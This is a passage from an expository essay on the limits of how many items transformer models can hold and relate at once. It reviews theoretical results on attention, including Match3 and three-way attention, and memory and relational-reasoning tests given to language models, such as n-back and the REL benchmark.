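The trade-off applies in full only if one code has to serve both purposes. A system could instead use a broad code to generalise and a narrow one to tell things apart. Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads with different queries and keys, so the network can learn several measures of similarity.

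Transformers also keep a separate vector for each position in a text or part of an image. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, tested how much this helps in the image model DINOv2. They showed it pictures of 18 coloured shapes and trained other networks to work out from its vectors which combinations of colour and shape were present. The single vector that summarises the whole image yielded 48.5 per cent of this information, while the vectors for the separate parts yielded 92.2 per cent. Separate positions can therefore preserve most bindings even when many objects share features. However, Huang and colleagues point out that the model does not necessarily use the information they can extract. Keeping positions separate makes it easier to hold more, but the model still has to find the right positions and relate their contents.

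Another way to avoid the limit is to process objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained some copies of Qwen2.5-VL to answer directly and others to list each object's coordinates, shape and colour first. Both groups learned to count up to ten objects. With 11 to 15 objects, accuracy fell to zero for the copies that answered directly, while the copies that listed objects first still did well. In a search task, both groups learned to find a single target, but only the copies that listed objects first succeeded when there were several targets, which should have made the task easier.

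Binding alone doesn't explain the counting result, because the direct copies had never seen an answer above ten, whereas the pointing copies could count their own lists. The search result is harder to explain that way, and it fits the prediction that training a network to handle many objects in one pass will produce shortcuts that don't generalise. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) found that even a simpler aid, adding visual structure to images, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on searches among 20 to 50 three-dimensional objects from 0.80 to 0.86.

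When a system processes objects one at a time, the limit still applies to each step, and the work takes longer as the number of objects grows. People also work this way, but a computer can take its steps much faster, so the delay may matter less.

*No Coincidence, George* also applies the argument about shared codes to the number of tasks a person can do at once. Two trains of thought that need the same codes at the same moment would interfere. Separate copies of an AI model avoid this because each has its own activations. Running more trains of thought therefore need not make any of them generalise worse, though it takes more computation.

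### Learning to use a larger memory

A system with ample memory may still have to learn what to keep in it. Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, trained a transformer to keep track of symbols while giving it full access to everything it had seen. They varied how many symbols it had to maintain at once but kept the task equally complex in other respects. The task was harder to learn when the transformer had to maintain more symbols. They suggest that human working memory limits may have arisen from this difficulty.

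A simulation described by Brown University (2025) suggests the same. One version of the model learned to group similar colours, such as blue and light blue. Another had ample storage but couldn't group anything. It was worse at both storing and retrieving colours, and apparently never learned to use the storage it had.

According to these theories, a larger memory requires more training. AI developers can give a model far more practice than a person could get in a lifetime, so they are better able to meet this requirement. But enlarging the memory without enough suitable practice may bring little improvement.

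Some researchers suspect that a small memory helps learners by directing them to simple patterns. Four items form only six pairs, while forty items form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and most of the apparent patterns among the forty will be coincidences. A learner who can consider only a few items at a time will miss complicated patterns but may find the simple ones sooner. This would be a reason to start with a small memory, not to keep one. Children's memory spans grow with age, and an AI system could likewise learn with a small memory and then work with a large one.

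Restricting what a network can learn from sometimes makes it learn faster. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) reviews networks in which the part that reasons receives only the relations between objects. For the series dog, cat, dog, that part receives the information that the first and third match and the second differs, but not that they are animals, so its input is the same for plane, car, plane. One such network learned patterns of this kind from as few as four examples, while standard networks needed thousands. It also worked well on new objects after training on only five of the 100 possible objects, while a standard transformer did not.

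This relational bottleneck limits the kind of information that gets through, not the number of items, so it is no evidence that a span of four is better than a span of forty. Webb and colleagues also note that large language models, which have no such restriction, can match college students on various analogy problems after training on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

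## Mathematical results on what attention can relate in one step

Mathematicians can use the formula for attention to derive limits on how many things a transformer can relate at once, whereas psychologists have to infer the human limits from people's mistakes.

### Every pair at once

Attention compares positions two at a time. Each score, qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, involves only positions *i* and *j*, and the network turns the exponentials of the scores into weights that add up to one. Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, illustrate attention with the phrase "the lazy dog". Suppose that in the first layer the exponentials for "dog" are 1 with "the", 6 with "lazy" and 3 with "dog" itself. They add up to ten, so the output for "dog" is

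0.1 v(the) + 0.6 v(lazy) + 0.3 v(dog)

If "a" replaces "the", the 1 may change, but "lazy" still gets exactly twice as much weight as "dog", because neither of those scores involves the first word. The first layer therefore can't make "dog" attend to "lazy" only when some third word is present. A later layer can do that, but only after an earlier one has combined two of the words.

A three-word phrase needs nine scores, or six in a language model, which compares each word only with itself and the words before it. The number of scores grows with the square of the length, so a thousand words need up to a million. No score depends on any other, so a chip can compute them all at the same time. People can relate about four variables but seem to do so in one train of thought, while a layer of attention can make up to a million comparisons at once, each between only two words.

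### Cancelling pairs and triples

In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) studied what this means with two puzzles about a list of N whole numbers. In Match2, the task is to determine, for each number, whether it and another number in the list add up to a multiple of a fixed number M. Match3 is the same, but with two other numbers instead of one. For example, if the list is 3, 6, 9, 11 and M is 20, the Match2 answer is yes for 9 and 11, because 9 + 11 = 20. The Match3 answer is yes for 3, 6 and 11, because 3 + 6 + 11 = 20.

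A single attention unit can solve Match2 with queries and keys of only three numbers each, however long the list is. The trick is to turn each number x into an angle θ = 360° × x/M and choose the queries and keys so that the score is

c cos(θᵢ + θⱼ)

where c is a large constant. The score reaches its maximum, c, when the two angles add up to a full turn. The angles for 9 and 11 are 162° and 198°, so their score is c, while 3 and 6 get −0.95c. Because the weights have to add up to one even when nothing matches, Sanford and colleagues add a blank token that always scores c. Its value is 0, and the value of every real number is 1. Without a match, the blank takes almost all the weight and the output is close to 0. With one match the output is about a half, and with more it is higher, so the rest of the layer only has to check whether the output exceeds a threshold.

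One layer can't solve Match3 in this way. If m is the length of the queries and keys, p the number of bits in each number and H the number of attention heads, Sanford and colleagues proved that

m × p × H > cN / log log N

for some constant c. Since log log N hardly grows at all, a list twice as long needs nearly twice as many heads, or queries and keys nearly twice as long, or nearly twice the precision.

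The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how much information people must exchange to solve a problem together. In the problem used here, Alice and Bob each have a calendar of n days and want to know whether they share a free day. Andrew Yao proved in 1979 that in the worst case they must exchange at least n bits. Sanford and colleagues turn this problem into a case of Match3. The first number in the list is 0. Alice writes the next n numbers, using i for each free day i and 1 for each busy day. Bob writes the last n, using M − i for each free day i and 1 for each busy day. The days are numbered from 2 so that the 1s never cancel anything. Two other numbers cancel the first exactly when Alice and Bob share a free day, because 0 + i + (M − i) = M.

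Now suppose a small layer could solve Match3. Its output at the first position is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums with one term for each position. Alice can add up the terms for her half of the list and send Bob the totals, and Bob can add his terms and finish the calculation. That takes roughly m × p × H bits. If this is much less than n, they have done what Yao proved impossible. A small layer can't solve Match3 because all the information the first position receives about Alice's half has to fit into a few totals, which Alice computes without knowing what Bob wrote.

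Match3 closely resembles 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. For decades computer scientists conjectured that no algorithm could solve 3SUM in much less than n² steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted this with an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude, that takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, that is about 1 per cent fewer steps than n². The refutation does not affect the limit on one layer, because that limit rests on Yao's theorem about how much information the two halves of the list must share, not on the conjecture. Running time could hardly have established that limit anyway, since a layer of attention already makes about N² comparisons, as many as the textbook algorithm for 3SUM has steps.

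The inequality leaves open whether a small layer could succeed by using extremely precise numbers. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* that even infinite precision doesn't help unless the number of heads, the length of the vectors or the size of the network that processes attention's output grows at least as fast as some fixed power of N.

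These theorems describe growth rates, so they reveal little about any one model. GPT-3, which Sanford and colleagues mention as an example, took in up to 2,048 tokens. Its queries were 128 numbers long, and each layer had 96 heads. With 16-bit numbers, m × p × H is about 197,000, so the inequality doesn't show that one of its layers would fail at Match3 on a full context. With a million tokens, a layer of that size might well fail.

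### Finding a triple and relating one

Match3 is hard because of the number of candidate pairs, not the addition. In a list of 1,000 numbers, about 500,000 pairs might cancel any given number. If a position already contains information about which other positions are relevant, one layer can bring together many more than three items.

Sanford and colleagues also proved this for a task they call sparse averaging, in which each position lists q others and must output the average of their contents. A single attention unit can do this if its queries and keys have a length of roughly q log N, whereas a recurrent network needs a running summary of about N bits. They use the same method for a version of Match3 in which all three numbers lie within K positions of one another. The layer copies everything in that neighbourhood into separate slots of one vector, and an ordinary network then examines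 the slots together. With ten positions on either side, the network examines 21 numbers at once.

In Halford's terms, the arity of such a step could be far above four. But Sanford and colleagues assume that the network that processes the slots can compute any function. A real network is limited in size and has to learn the function from examples, so 21 slots may be far more than it can use.

Another version of Match3 requires two of the three numbers to be neighbours. Two layers can solve it with vectors of only three dimensions. The first layer adds up each pair of neighbours, and the second treats each sum as a single number and solves Match2. This closely resembles Halford's conceptual chunking.

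Sanford and colleagues suspect that most practical problems involving sequences can be broken down into relations between pairs. For example, a language model can link a subject, a verb and an object by linking two of them first and then adding the third. The three words are also usually close together. If the researchers are right, a network that could search all triples at once would gain little on ordinary text. They suggest that linguists and computer scientists look for practical three-way problems that transformers fail to solve.

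### More layers

Two layers can easily handle even the lists in the proof about Alice and Bob. The first can check each of Alice's numbers for a partner that cancels it, and the second can check whether any number has one. *InfoFlow* (2026) proves a similar gap between one layer and two for a different task.

A problem that one layer can't solve doesn't necessarily have a high arity. Suppose a text lists everyone's mother and everyone's employer, and the question is who employs Ann's mother. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that one small layer can't answer questions of this form when the lists are long, even though they involve only two binary relations in a row. Two layers are enough, one to find the mother and one to look up her employer. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also considered the harder task of working out, for every pair of researchers, whether the two share a co-author, and they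 see no obvious solution with any fixed number of layers.

Nobody knows whether several layers can solve Match3 in general. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that they can't, unless the width, depth, vector length or precision of the network grows polynomially with N. Informally, they argue that if three cancelling numbers are hidden in a long list of random ones, any two of the three look just as random as the rest. Nothing in the numbers indicates which pairs to bring together, and a small network can try only a small share of them. A large enough network can solve the problem by checking a batch of pairs in each layer, but this method requires its depth times its vector length to grow with N².

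The conjecture still appears to be open in December 2026. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves limits for networks with several layers, but for a different problem, long chains of look-ups like the one about Ann's mother. Some later papers report the conjecture as a proven result. *Fast and Simplex* (Roy, Chou and colleagues, 2025) states that Match3 has been shown to require exponentially many layers of standard attention, but the proof covers only one layer, and the conjectured growth is polynomial, not exponential. *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (Das, Gupta and Gupta, 2026) correctly describes the theory as applying to a single layer.

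### Written steps

Suppose a text records, minute by minute, whether someone pressed a light switch, and the question is whether the light is on at the end. A network can combine neighbouring entries into pairs, then neighbouring pairs into fours, and so on, which takes 10 layers for about a thousand entries and 20 for a million. In work that Sanford and colleagues summarise, Bingbin Liu and colleagues (2022) proved that transformers can work out the final state of any process with a fixed number of possible states, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

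However, a trained model has a fixed number of layers, so it may fail on a long enough record. With chain of thought, the model can instead write down whether the light is on after each entry, so each step relates only the previous state and one new entry. This takes one step per entry.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) showed how the abilities of a fixed-depth transformer grow with the number of steps it writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, writing them adds little. With about as many steps as the input has tokens, the transformer can follow any process like the light switch. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In a closely related result, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) proved that if a circuit of T logic gates can compute an answer, a small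 transformer can compute it by writing T steps, one for each gate.

Any computation can be broken into steps that each combine two inputs into one output, as an "and" gate does, provided there is somewhere to write the intermediate results. This is true however many things the computation relates. A limit on how much a system can relate at once therefore determines how long the work takes, but has little effect on what the system can eventually work out.

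The work can still take very long. To solve Match3 in writing, a model could add two numbers on each line and use one look-up, as in Match2, to check whether any number in the list cancels the sum. With 1,000 numbers, this takes up to 1,000 lines to settle whether one number has a match, and about 500,000 to settle it for all of them. Better methods may need fewer lines, but there is a limit to how many they can save. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) derives bounds on the number of reasoning tokens from a simplified model, in which each step can use only a short summary of the earlier text and a few tokens that attention selects from it. If the summary is too short and the steps too few, two texts with different correct answers can lead to the same look-ups at every step. The model then writes the same reasoning for both and gets one wrong.

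Most of these theorems show that suitable weights exist but don't guarantee that training will find them. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that, for one kind of symbolic problem, the usual training method does lead to step-by-step reasoning.

### Three positions at once

Engineers can also change attention itself so that it compares three positions. In 2-simplicial attention, named after the mathematical term for a triangle, each position has a second key r as well as its query and first key. The score for positions *i*, *j* and *m* is

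sᵢⱼₘ = (1/√d) Σₗ qᵢₗ kⱼₗ rₘₗ

where the sum runs over the entries of the three vectors. Each pair (*j*, *m*) then gets a weight, and these weights add up to one. A single unit of this kind can solve Match3 with vectors of five numbers, as Sanford and colleagues proved.

"The lazy dog" now needs 27 scores instead of nine, and a thousand words need a billion instead of a million. Each further position in the comparison would multiply the number of scores by N again, much as each further slot multiplies the size of Halford's tensors.

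Roy and colleagues made this practical by using windows. Each position considers only the pairs formed from 512 nearby positions for the first key and 32 for the second, which takes about as much computation as ordinary attention over 48,000 tokens. They trained three pairs of language models. The models in each pair had the same number of parameters and saw the same amount of text, but one used three-way attention in every fourth layer. The table gives the difference that three-way attention made to the loss, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the correct answer. Active parameters are those the model uses for any one token.

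| Active parameters | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (exam questions) | MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.8% | +0.2% | 0.0% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | −1.5% | −1.2% | −0.7% | −1.0% |
| 3.5 billion | −2.3% | −1.1% | −2.2% | −0.5% |

The smallest model gained nothing and the larger ones gained a little. Going from two positions to three is a 50% increase. If we measure performance as the inverse of the loss, the GSM8K result at 3.5 billion parameters gives an E of about 0.06. This may understate the benefit, because only a quarter of the layers changed and one of the three positions always had to be close by. Roy and colleagues also didn't report how many more problems the models solved, which could have risen by more or less than the loss fell.

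Roy and colleagues see more promise in how the loss falls as models grow. They fit the loss as proportional to 1/Sᵅ, where S is the number of active parameters, so a larger α means faster improvement with size. For GSM8K, the fitted α rose from 0.142 to 0.168. At those rates, a model with ten times as many active parameters would have a loss 32 per cent lower instead of 28 per cent. But each fit uses only three model sizes, and on MMLU and MBPP the advantage was smaller at 3.5 billion parameters than at 2 billion. They also describe their software as far from ready for production.

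Das and colleagues do without windows. They multiply each possible second key by the query, entry by entry, which turns the three-way score into an ordinary comparison between this product and the first key. They then approximate the sum over all first keys with a running summary of fixed size, and compute the sum over second keys exactly. The number of operations grows with N² instead of N³, although each pair of positions takes about 33,000 operations, compared with a few hundred in standard attention. In a model trained on 15 billion tokens, replacing six layers of standard attention with this version lowered the loss on new text from 2.35 to 2.32 and raised accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 32 to 33 per cent. Das and colleagues trained each model only once and at one size, so chance could account for part of these differences.

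Strassen attention, which Kozachinskiy and colleagues propose, takes a different approach. Its score for three positions is the sum of three ordinary comparisons, one for each pair among them. This lets a computer do most of the work by matrix multiplication, at a cost of about N^2.37 with the methods known in 2025. One layer can still solve Match3, because checking whether three numbers add up to zero only requires products of pairs:

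(a + b + c)² = a² + b² + c² + 2ab + 2bc + 2ca

The score is the negative of this square, so it is highest when the sum is zero. The arithmetic that relates the three numbers can therefore be pairwise, and standard attention's limitation is that it cannot choose two positions jointly. In their experiments, Strassen attention did significantly better than standard attention on Match3 and the other tasks they had designed to require such choices.

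### Triangles in protein models

Three-way comparison has its clearest practical use in predicting the shapes of proteins. If one part of a protein is close to a second and the second is close to a third, the first and third can't be far apart. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for this task, therefore stores a vector zᵢⱼ for every pair of positions and updates it using every possible third position. One way to do so is triangle multiplication:

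new zᵢⱼ = Σₘ (A zᵢₘ) ⊙ (B zⱼₘ)

A and B are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The amount of computation again grows with the cube of the length.

Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small version of Match3 in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations*. They trained networks of about 1,000 parameters to detect whether any three of 16 numbers added up to a multiple of 64. Every design performed poorly with very little training data. With more data and more layers, standard attention consistently did worse than both triangle multiplication and three-way attention, as the theory suggests. Triangle multiplication did best in networks with few layers.

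On real molecules, a network built on triangle multiplication scored 0.78 for the accuracy of predicted distances, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a transformer that processed only the sequence scored 0.70. The triangle network also predicted 23 per cent of antibody–antigen complexes acceptably, compared with 8 per cent for the transformer. On 27 RNA structures, the transformer was slightly better. The triangle network's gains were much larger than those the language models showed, in a field where the geometry does involve three points at a time.

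The triangle network also used nearly 19 times as many operations in training, though only 16 per cent more processor time. It also had a vector for every pair of positions, so it could hold more as well as relate more. One experiment helps to separate these two effects by keeping the pair vectors but replacing triangle multiplication with simple averages along rows and columns. In a small model, this reduced the distance score only from 0.71 to 0.69, but it reduced the share of contacts between molecules that the model predicted well from 42 to 35 per cent.

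## Memory and relational reasoning tests given to language models

Researchers have given trained language models memory tests from psychology and reasoning problems that involve increasing numbers of items. The whole problem usually stays in the context window, so a model fails by either retrieving the wrong information or misusing what it retrieves.

### Measuring memory with the n-back task

The n-back task, in which each item has to be compared with the one n steps earlier, has become a common test of language models. A typical series has 24 letters, of which eight are matches, so a model that always answers "no match" is right two thirds of the time. Researchers therefore often use a measure called d′ ("d prime"), which compares the rate of correct detections H with the rate of false alarms F:

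d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Someone who detects 84 per cent of the matches and raises false alarms on 16 per cent of the other letters has a d′ of about 2, and someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. *Working Memory Identifies Reasoning Limits in Language Models* (Zhang, Jian and colleagues, 2024) reports average human d′ scores between 3.39 and 4.05 for a version that uses positions in a four-by-four grid. Small language models scored between 0.01 and 2.51, while GPT-4 matched or beat people on some one-back tests.

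Gong and colleagues had concluded from GPT-3.5's poor three-back scores that its working memory was about as limited as a person's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models were doing the wrong task. To check, they had each model name the letter it was using for comparison. On the two-back task, four of the smaller models named the right letter at most 15 per cent of the time. The weakest compared each letter with the one before it, even after a full demonstration. Mid-performing models, including GPT-3.5, tended to start with the right task but drift towards an easier version as their errors accumulated.

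The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99 per cent of the time on two-back and 93 per cent on three-back. On ten-back, after seeing worked examples of all the easier versions, it was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing among 20 letters. The format probably helped, because writing down the retrieved letter splits the task into two steps, finding the letter and comparing it.

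### Imprecise attention or interference?

Even models that understand the task get worse as n increases. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) trained tiny transformers on n-back to find out why. In a network with one layer and one attention head, attention spread over more letters as n increased, and accuracy fell. They suggested that attention is too imprecise to single out the right position. However, most of their networks with a second layer or more heads scored above 95 per cent at every n they compared, so it was unclear whether the explanation applied to large models.

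*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters on the n-back task. Each model first saw three solved series, and the correct answers to earlier letters stayed visible. The median d′, which measures how well matches are distinguished from non-matches, fell from 2.57 on one-back to 0.52 on six-back. Most errors involved lures, which are letters that match an earlier letter at nearly the right distance. In the series K, P, T, K, the last K is a lure on a two-back test because the first K is three steps back. On two-back, the models accepted a median of 79 per cent of lures that were one step off as matches, compared with 4 per cent of other non-matches. People also mistake lures for matches.

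If imprecise attention causes these errors, attention should be in the wrong place when a model errs, and sharpening it should help. The errors could instead come from interference, where attention is on the right letter but traces of other letters in the activations distort the answer. In that case, removing those traces should help more than sharpening attention.

When models missed a real match, their most important attention heads usually still gave the correct letter more attention than its neighbours. The heads attended elsewhere on a median of 16 per cent of misses on two-back and 7 per cent on three-back, but in the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 68 and 51 per cent. When models mistook a lure for a match, a neighbouring position, typically the lure's, got more attention than the correct one over 90 per cent of the time. Gong explains that these heads search for earlier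 copies of the current letter, so they are drawn to lures. The model then has to take into account how far back the copy was. A simple classifier could read this distance from the models' activations, and on two-back it correctly identified 95 per cent of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches. The models had therefore computed the distance but made little use of it in their answers.

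Gong then changed the activations directly.

| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen attention in the three main heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the competing items' letter information | +0.60 |
| Remove the same number of random dimensions instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the correct item's letter information | −1.54 |

Removing the competing information helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and n. On three-back, it raised Qwen2.5-14B's d′ from 1.60 to 3.38. The benefit came almost entirely from fewer false alarms.

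A simplified version of Gong's mathematical model shows why the two changes differ so much. Let S be the difference a real match makes to the evidence for answering "match", L the amount by which lures reduce that difference, C the variance caused by competing letters and R the remaining noise. If a researcher removes a share *a* of the competing information, then

d′ = (S − (1 − a)L) ÷ √((1 − a)²C + R)

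When S = 3 and the other quantities equal 1, removing half the competing information raises d′ from 1.4 to 2.2. Many attention heads in many layers contribute to L and C, so sharpening one head removes only that head's contribution.

A weakness of the experiment is that Gong had to know the correct position to spare it. Removing all the other letters therefore also gives the model a strong hint about which position counts, which may account for some of the improvement. But together with the classifier's success, the results support interference much better than imprecise attention, at least in models of this size.

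The limit isn't built into transformers. Gong trained small ones on n-back from scratch. A one-layer model without the usual residual connections declined from a d′ of 2.67 on one-back to 2.15 on six-back, while a two-layer model with them stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 at every n. The first layer can copy the letter from n steps earlier to the current position, and the second can compare it with the current letter. The 15 language models have between six and 48 layers, more than enough for this method, but training on ordinary text does little to develop it.

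### Keeping track of changing values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, used a task closer to everyday record-keeping. A model reads a stream of updates, such as "tools: plunger" or "landform: valley", and then gives the latest value in each category. The test used 46 categories, with between three and 400 updates each. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the right category, until, at the highest update counts, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. When older information disrupts memory for newer information, psychologists call it proactive interference.

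The length of the text can't fully explain these errors. In another experiment, Wang and Sun kept the number of categories and updates fixed but varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect when they asked about two categories and below 5 per cent when they asked about 46. Among 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better, but the size of the context window made no significant difference. This suggests that a longer window alone probably wouldn't help much, because these models were limited by how well they could distinguish similar items.

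Telling a model to forget the earlier updates raised accuracy by less than ten points. A fabricated exchange that made the earlier updates look like a finished task worked much better. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates as it normally did on 30 to 45. Wang and Sun contrast the steady decline in models' accuracy with psychology experiments in which people's recall levels off after a certain amount of interference. They finished testing in May 2025, so the comparison doesn't cover current models.

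Written reasoning helped in only one of the four pairs of models that Wang and Sun compared, but it made a very large difference in *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). In its problems, three people gain, lose or exchange points. For example, if Leo has 15 points, Carol gives him two, and he then loses two and another three, the model must work out that he has 12. The researchers gave 18 models the same 60 problems, each with three, five or seven updates, under two conditions. One condition asked for just the number and allowed only 16 tokens, and the other asked for written steps.

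| Test | Correct answers across 18 models |
|---|---|
| A single arithmetic step | 84.9% |
| Three to seven updates, answer only | 31.7% |
| The same problems with written steps | 88.0% |

The figure of 31.7 per cent is partly an artefact of the token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved none of the 60 problems without written steps and all 60 with them, and on a set of longer problems the token limit cut off all its answers. GPT-5.2 solved 56 without written steps, so how much a model can track without them varies greatly. Every model still has a limit, since none exceeded 10 per cent on problems with 50 or more updates. The researchers tested written steps only on the short problems, where 12 of the models got every answer right.

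The two studies' findings on written reasoning probably differ because keeping a running score produces intermediate results to write down, while finding the latest value in a category does not. In the second task, a model can make its mistake in the first value it writes down.

Hou and colleagues also asked for several people's scores at once. Average accuracy was 28.6 per cent for one score and 23.3 per cent for four, even though all four had to be right and the four-score problems had more updates in total. GPT-5.2 made no mistakes. This looks nothing like a human limit of four items, although a model that reports four numbers in turn may also work them out one at a time.

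### Long spans and poor card sorting

People with larger working memories tend to be better at many other things, but this need not be true of models. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six open models from 2024 a set of psychological tests. In one, operation span, the test-taker checks simple equations and has to remember a number after each one. The models recalled 92 to 99 per cent of the numbers, compared with about 53 per cent for people. The models could also repeat 50 digits.

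The same models did worse than people on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The cards differ in the number, colour and shape of their symbols, and the test-taker has to work out the sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". The rule then changes without warning. People usually sort 70 to 80 per cent of the cards correctly, and every model scored well below that, even when the instructions spelled out a strategy. The models also scored below human norms on a test of ignoring distracting letters. Two small reasoning models did better on the distraction test but not on the cards.

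de Langis and colleagues conclude that working memory is not what holds back these models' intelligence. The human figures came from published norms, and much stronger models now exist, so the gap in card sorting may have closed. But the results do show that a system can have a far longer span than people without the problem-solving that usually accompanies a long span in people. They also fit Engle's view that the human correlation depends largely on control of attention, which includes dropping a rule that no longer works.

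### A benchmark for relational complexity

REL is a set of problems in algebra, biology and chemistry designed to measure how many things a model can relate at once. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) uses relational complexity in much the same sense as Halford, and separates it from operand complexity, the difficulty of working out what each of the related things is. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and concluded that models have a limit tied to the number of things they must relate at once, and that more reasoning steps don't remove it.

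In REL's main biology task, a model receives DNA sequences and a family tree, and has to name every species that shares a stretch of DNA with others to which it is only distantly related. REL counts each of these species as another thing to bind. Average accuracy across the three models fell from 35 per cent with four such species to 1 per cent with 25.

The researchers also varied the length of the sequences, the length of the shared stretch and how closely the species were related. Relational complexity on its own accounted for 24 per cent of the explainable variance for Claude, 32 per cent for Gemini and 44 per cent for GPT-5.2. The next most important factor accounted for 7, 17 and 6 per cent respectively. Complexity was the best single predictor, but it accounted for less than half of the explainable variance in each model, so the claim in the paper's discussion that it explains most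 of the variance is too strong.

More test-time compute made little difference. In two of the algebra tasks, raising the reasoning limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens generally improved accuracy by two or three percentage points. In chemistry, the average change was 0.4 per cent. Running GPT-5.2 five times on each biology question and keeping the best answer helped on questions with four species, but hardly at all on those with ten or more.

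### What makes these problems hard?

A solver can work through the 25 species by comparing two sequences at a time, writing down which ones share a stretch of DNA, then checking their distances on the tree. This takes a long time, but the solver never has to consider more than a few things at once. By Halford's rule that a task is only as complex as its most complex step, this task doesn't get more complex as species are added.

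The scoring alone could produce the steep fall, even if the model has no special difficulty relating many things at once, because an answer counts only if the whole list is right. If a model judges each relevant species correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all four right with probability p⁴ and all 25 right with probability p²⁵. A score of 35 per cent with four species implies that p is about 0.77, which predicts a score of about 0.1 per cent with 25. The actual score was higher, at 1 per cent, though independence is a rough assumption.

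The researchers also tried splitting the task into steps, telling a model to scan the DNA in blocks of ten columns, list the matching species in each block, look for recurring groups and then check the tree. Accuracy rose from 45 to 65 per cent with four species and from 15 to 25 per cent with ten, but stayed at 5 per cent with 25. They attribute this to difficulty keeping many bindings in parallel. But errors in a long series of comparisons would produce the same pattern, and a sequence of 1,000 columns has 100 blocks to scan.

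The complexity count can be misleading, as one of REL's algebra problems shows. The problem is a numerical version of Raven's matrices in which the solver chooses the missing number from eight options.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 723 | 38 | 761 |
| 152 | 204 | 356 |
| 233 | 279 | ? |

The third number in each row is the sum of the first two, so the answer is 512. REL gives this rule a complexity of three, as Halford does for addition. In a grid with nine columns, where the last number in each row is the sum of the other eight, REL gives the rule a complexity of nine. But anyone who knows the rule can add the eight numbers one at a time.

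Finding the rule is much harder, because each column may be added or subtracted, and the solver isn't told which. Three columns allow four possible combinations of signs, nine allow 256, and 30 allow more than 500 million. A solver can avoid trying them all by treating the signs as unknowns in a set of equations, but that is a long calculation too. On the nine-by-nine grids, only GPT-5.2 did better than guessing, scoring 21 per cent, and all three models failed on larger grids.

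Other results also suggest that finding the rule is a large part of the difficulty. In two sets of three-dimensional grids, the missing number always depended on four or five others, whatever the grid's size. Larger grids gave more examples of the rule, and accuracy rose from 56–64 per cent to 77–87 per cent in one set and from 41–50 per cent to 53–64 per cent in the other. If the models couldn't relate four or five numbers, extra examples shouldn't have helped. In another task, every row contained the same numbers in a different order. Claude often kept switching between possible rules until it ran out of tokens, but when it settled on one, it usually chose correctly and then almost always found the missing number.

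That task also shows that complexity does not reliably predict difficulty. It has nine numbers per row, and so a nominal complexity of nine, yet OpenAI's model scored 91 per cent and Claude 75 per cent. On three-by-three grids with sums, which also used five-digit numbers but have a complexity of three, they scored 25 and 21 per cent. In chemistry, average scores were 65.7 per cent on one task and 38.1 per cent on another, though both have a complexity of two.

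A second biology task is closer to the interactions in Halford's bar graphs. The model is given data on how well a protein works with every combination of several mutations and must choose the best explanation of the pattern. With two mutations, GPT-5.2 was right about 80 per cent of the time. Averaged across the available data sets, its score was 27 per cent with three mutations, 45 with four, 14 with five and 9 with six. Guessing would give 25 per cent with three or more mutations. If five or six mutations were merely too complicated for the model, it should have scored about 25 per cent, so the lower scores suggest that something systematically led it to wrong answers.

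The sample question suggests a possible reason. A protein scores 2.40 normally, 1.75 with one mutation, 1.25 with the other and 0.57 with both. If the effects of the mutations simply added up, the last score would be

1.75 + 1.25 − 2.40 = 0.60

The options are that the score with both mutations is higher than this prediction, lower than it, or well predicted by it. The score is slightly lower. But REL ignores differences smaller than 12 per cent of the gap between the best and worst scores, which is 0.22 here, so the correct answer is "well predicted". The question doesn't mention this cut-off. With more mutations, similar cut-offs determine which interactions count, so a model could calculate every interaction correctly and still choose the wrong option.

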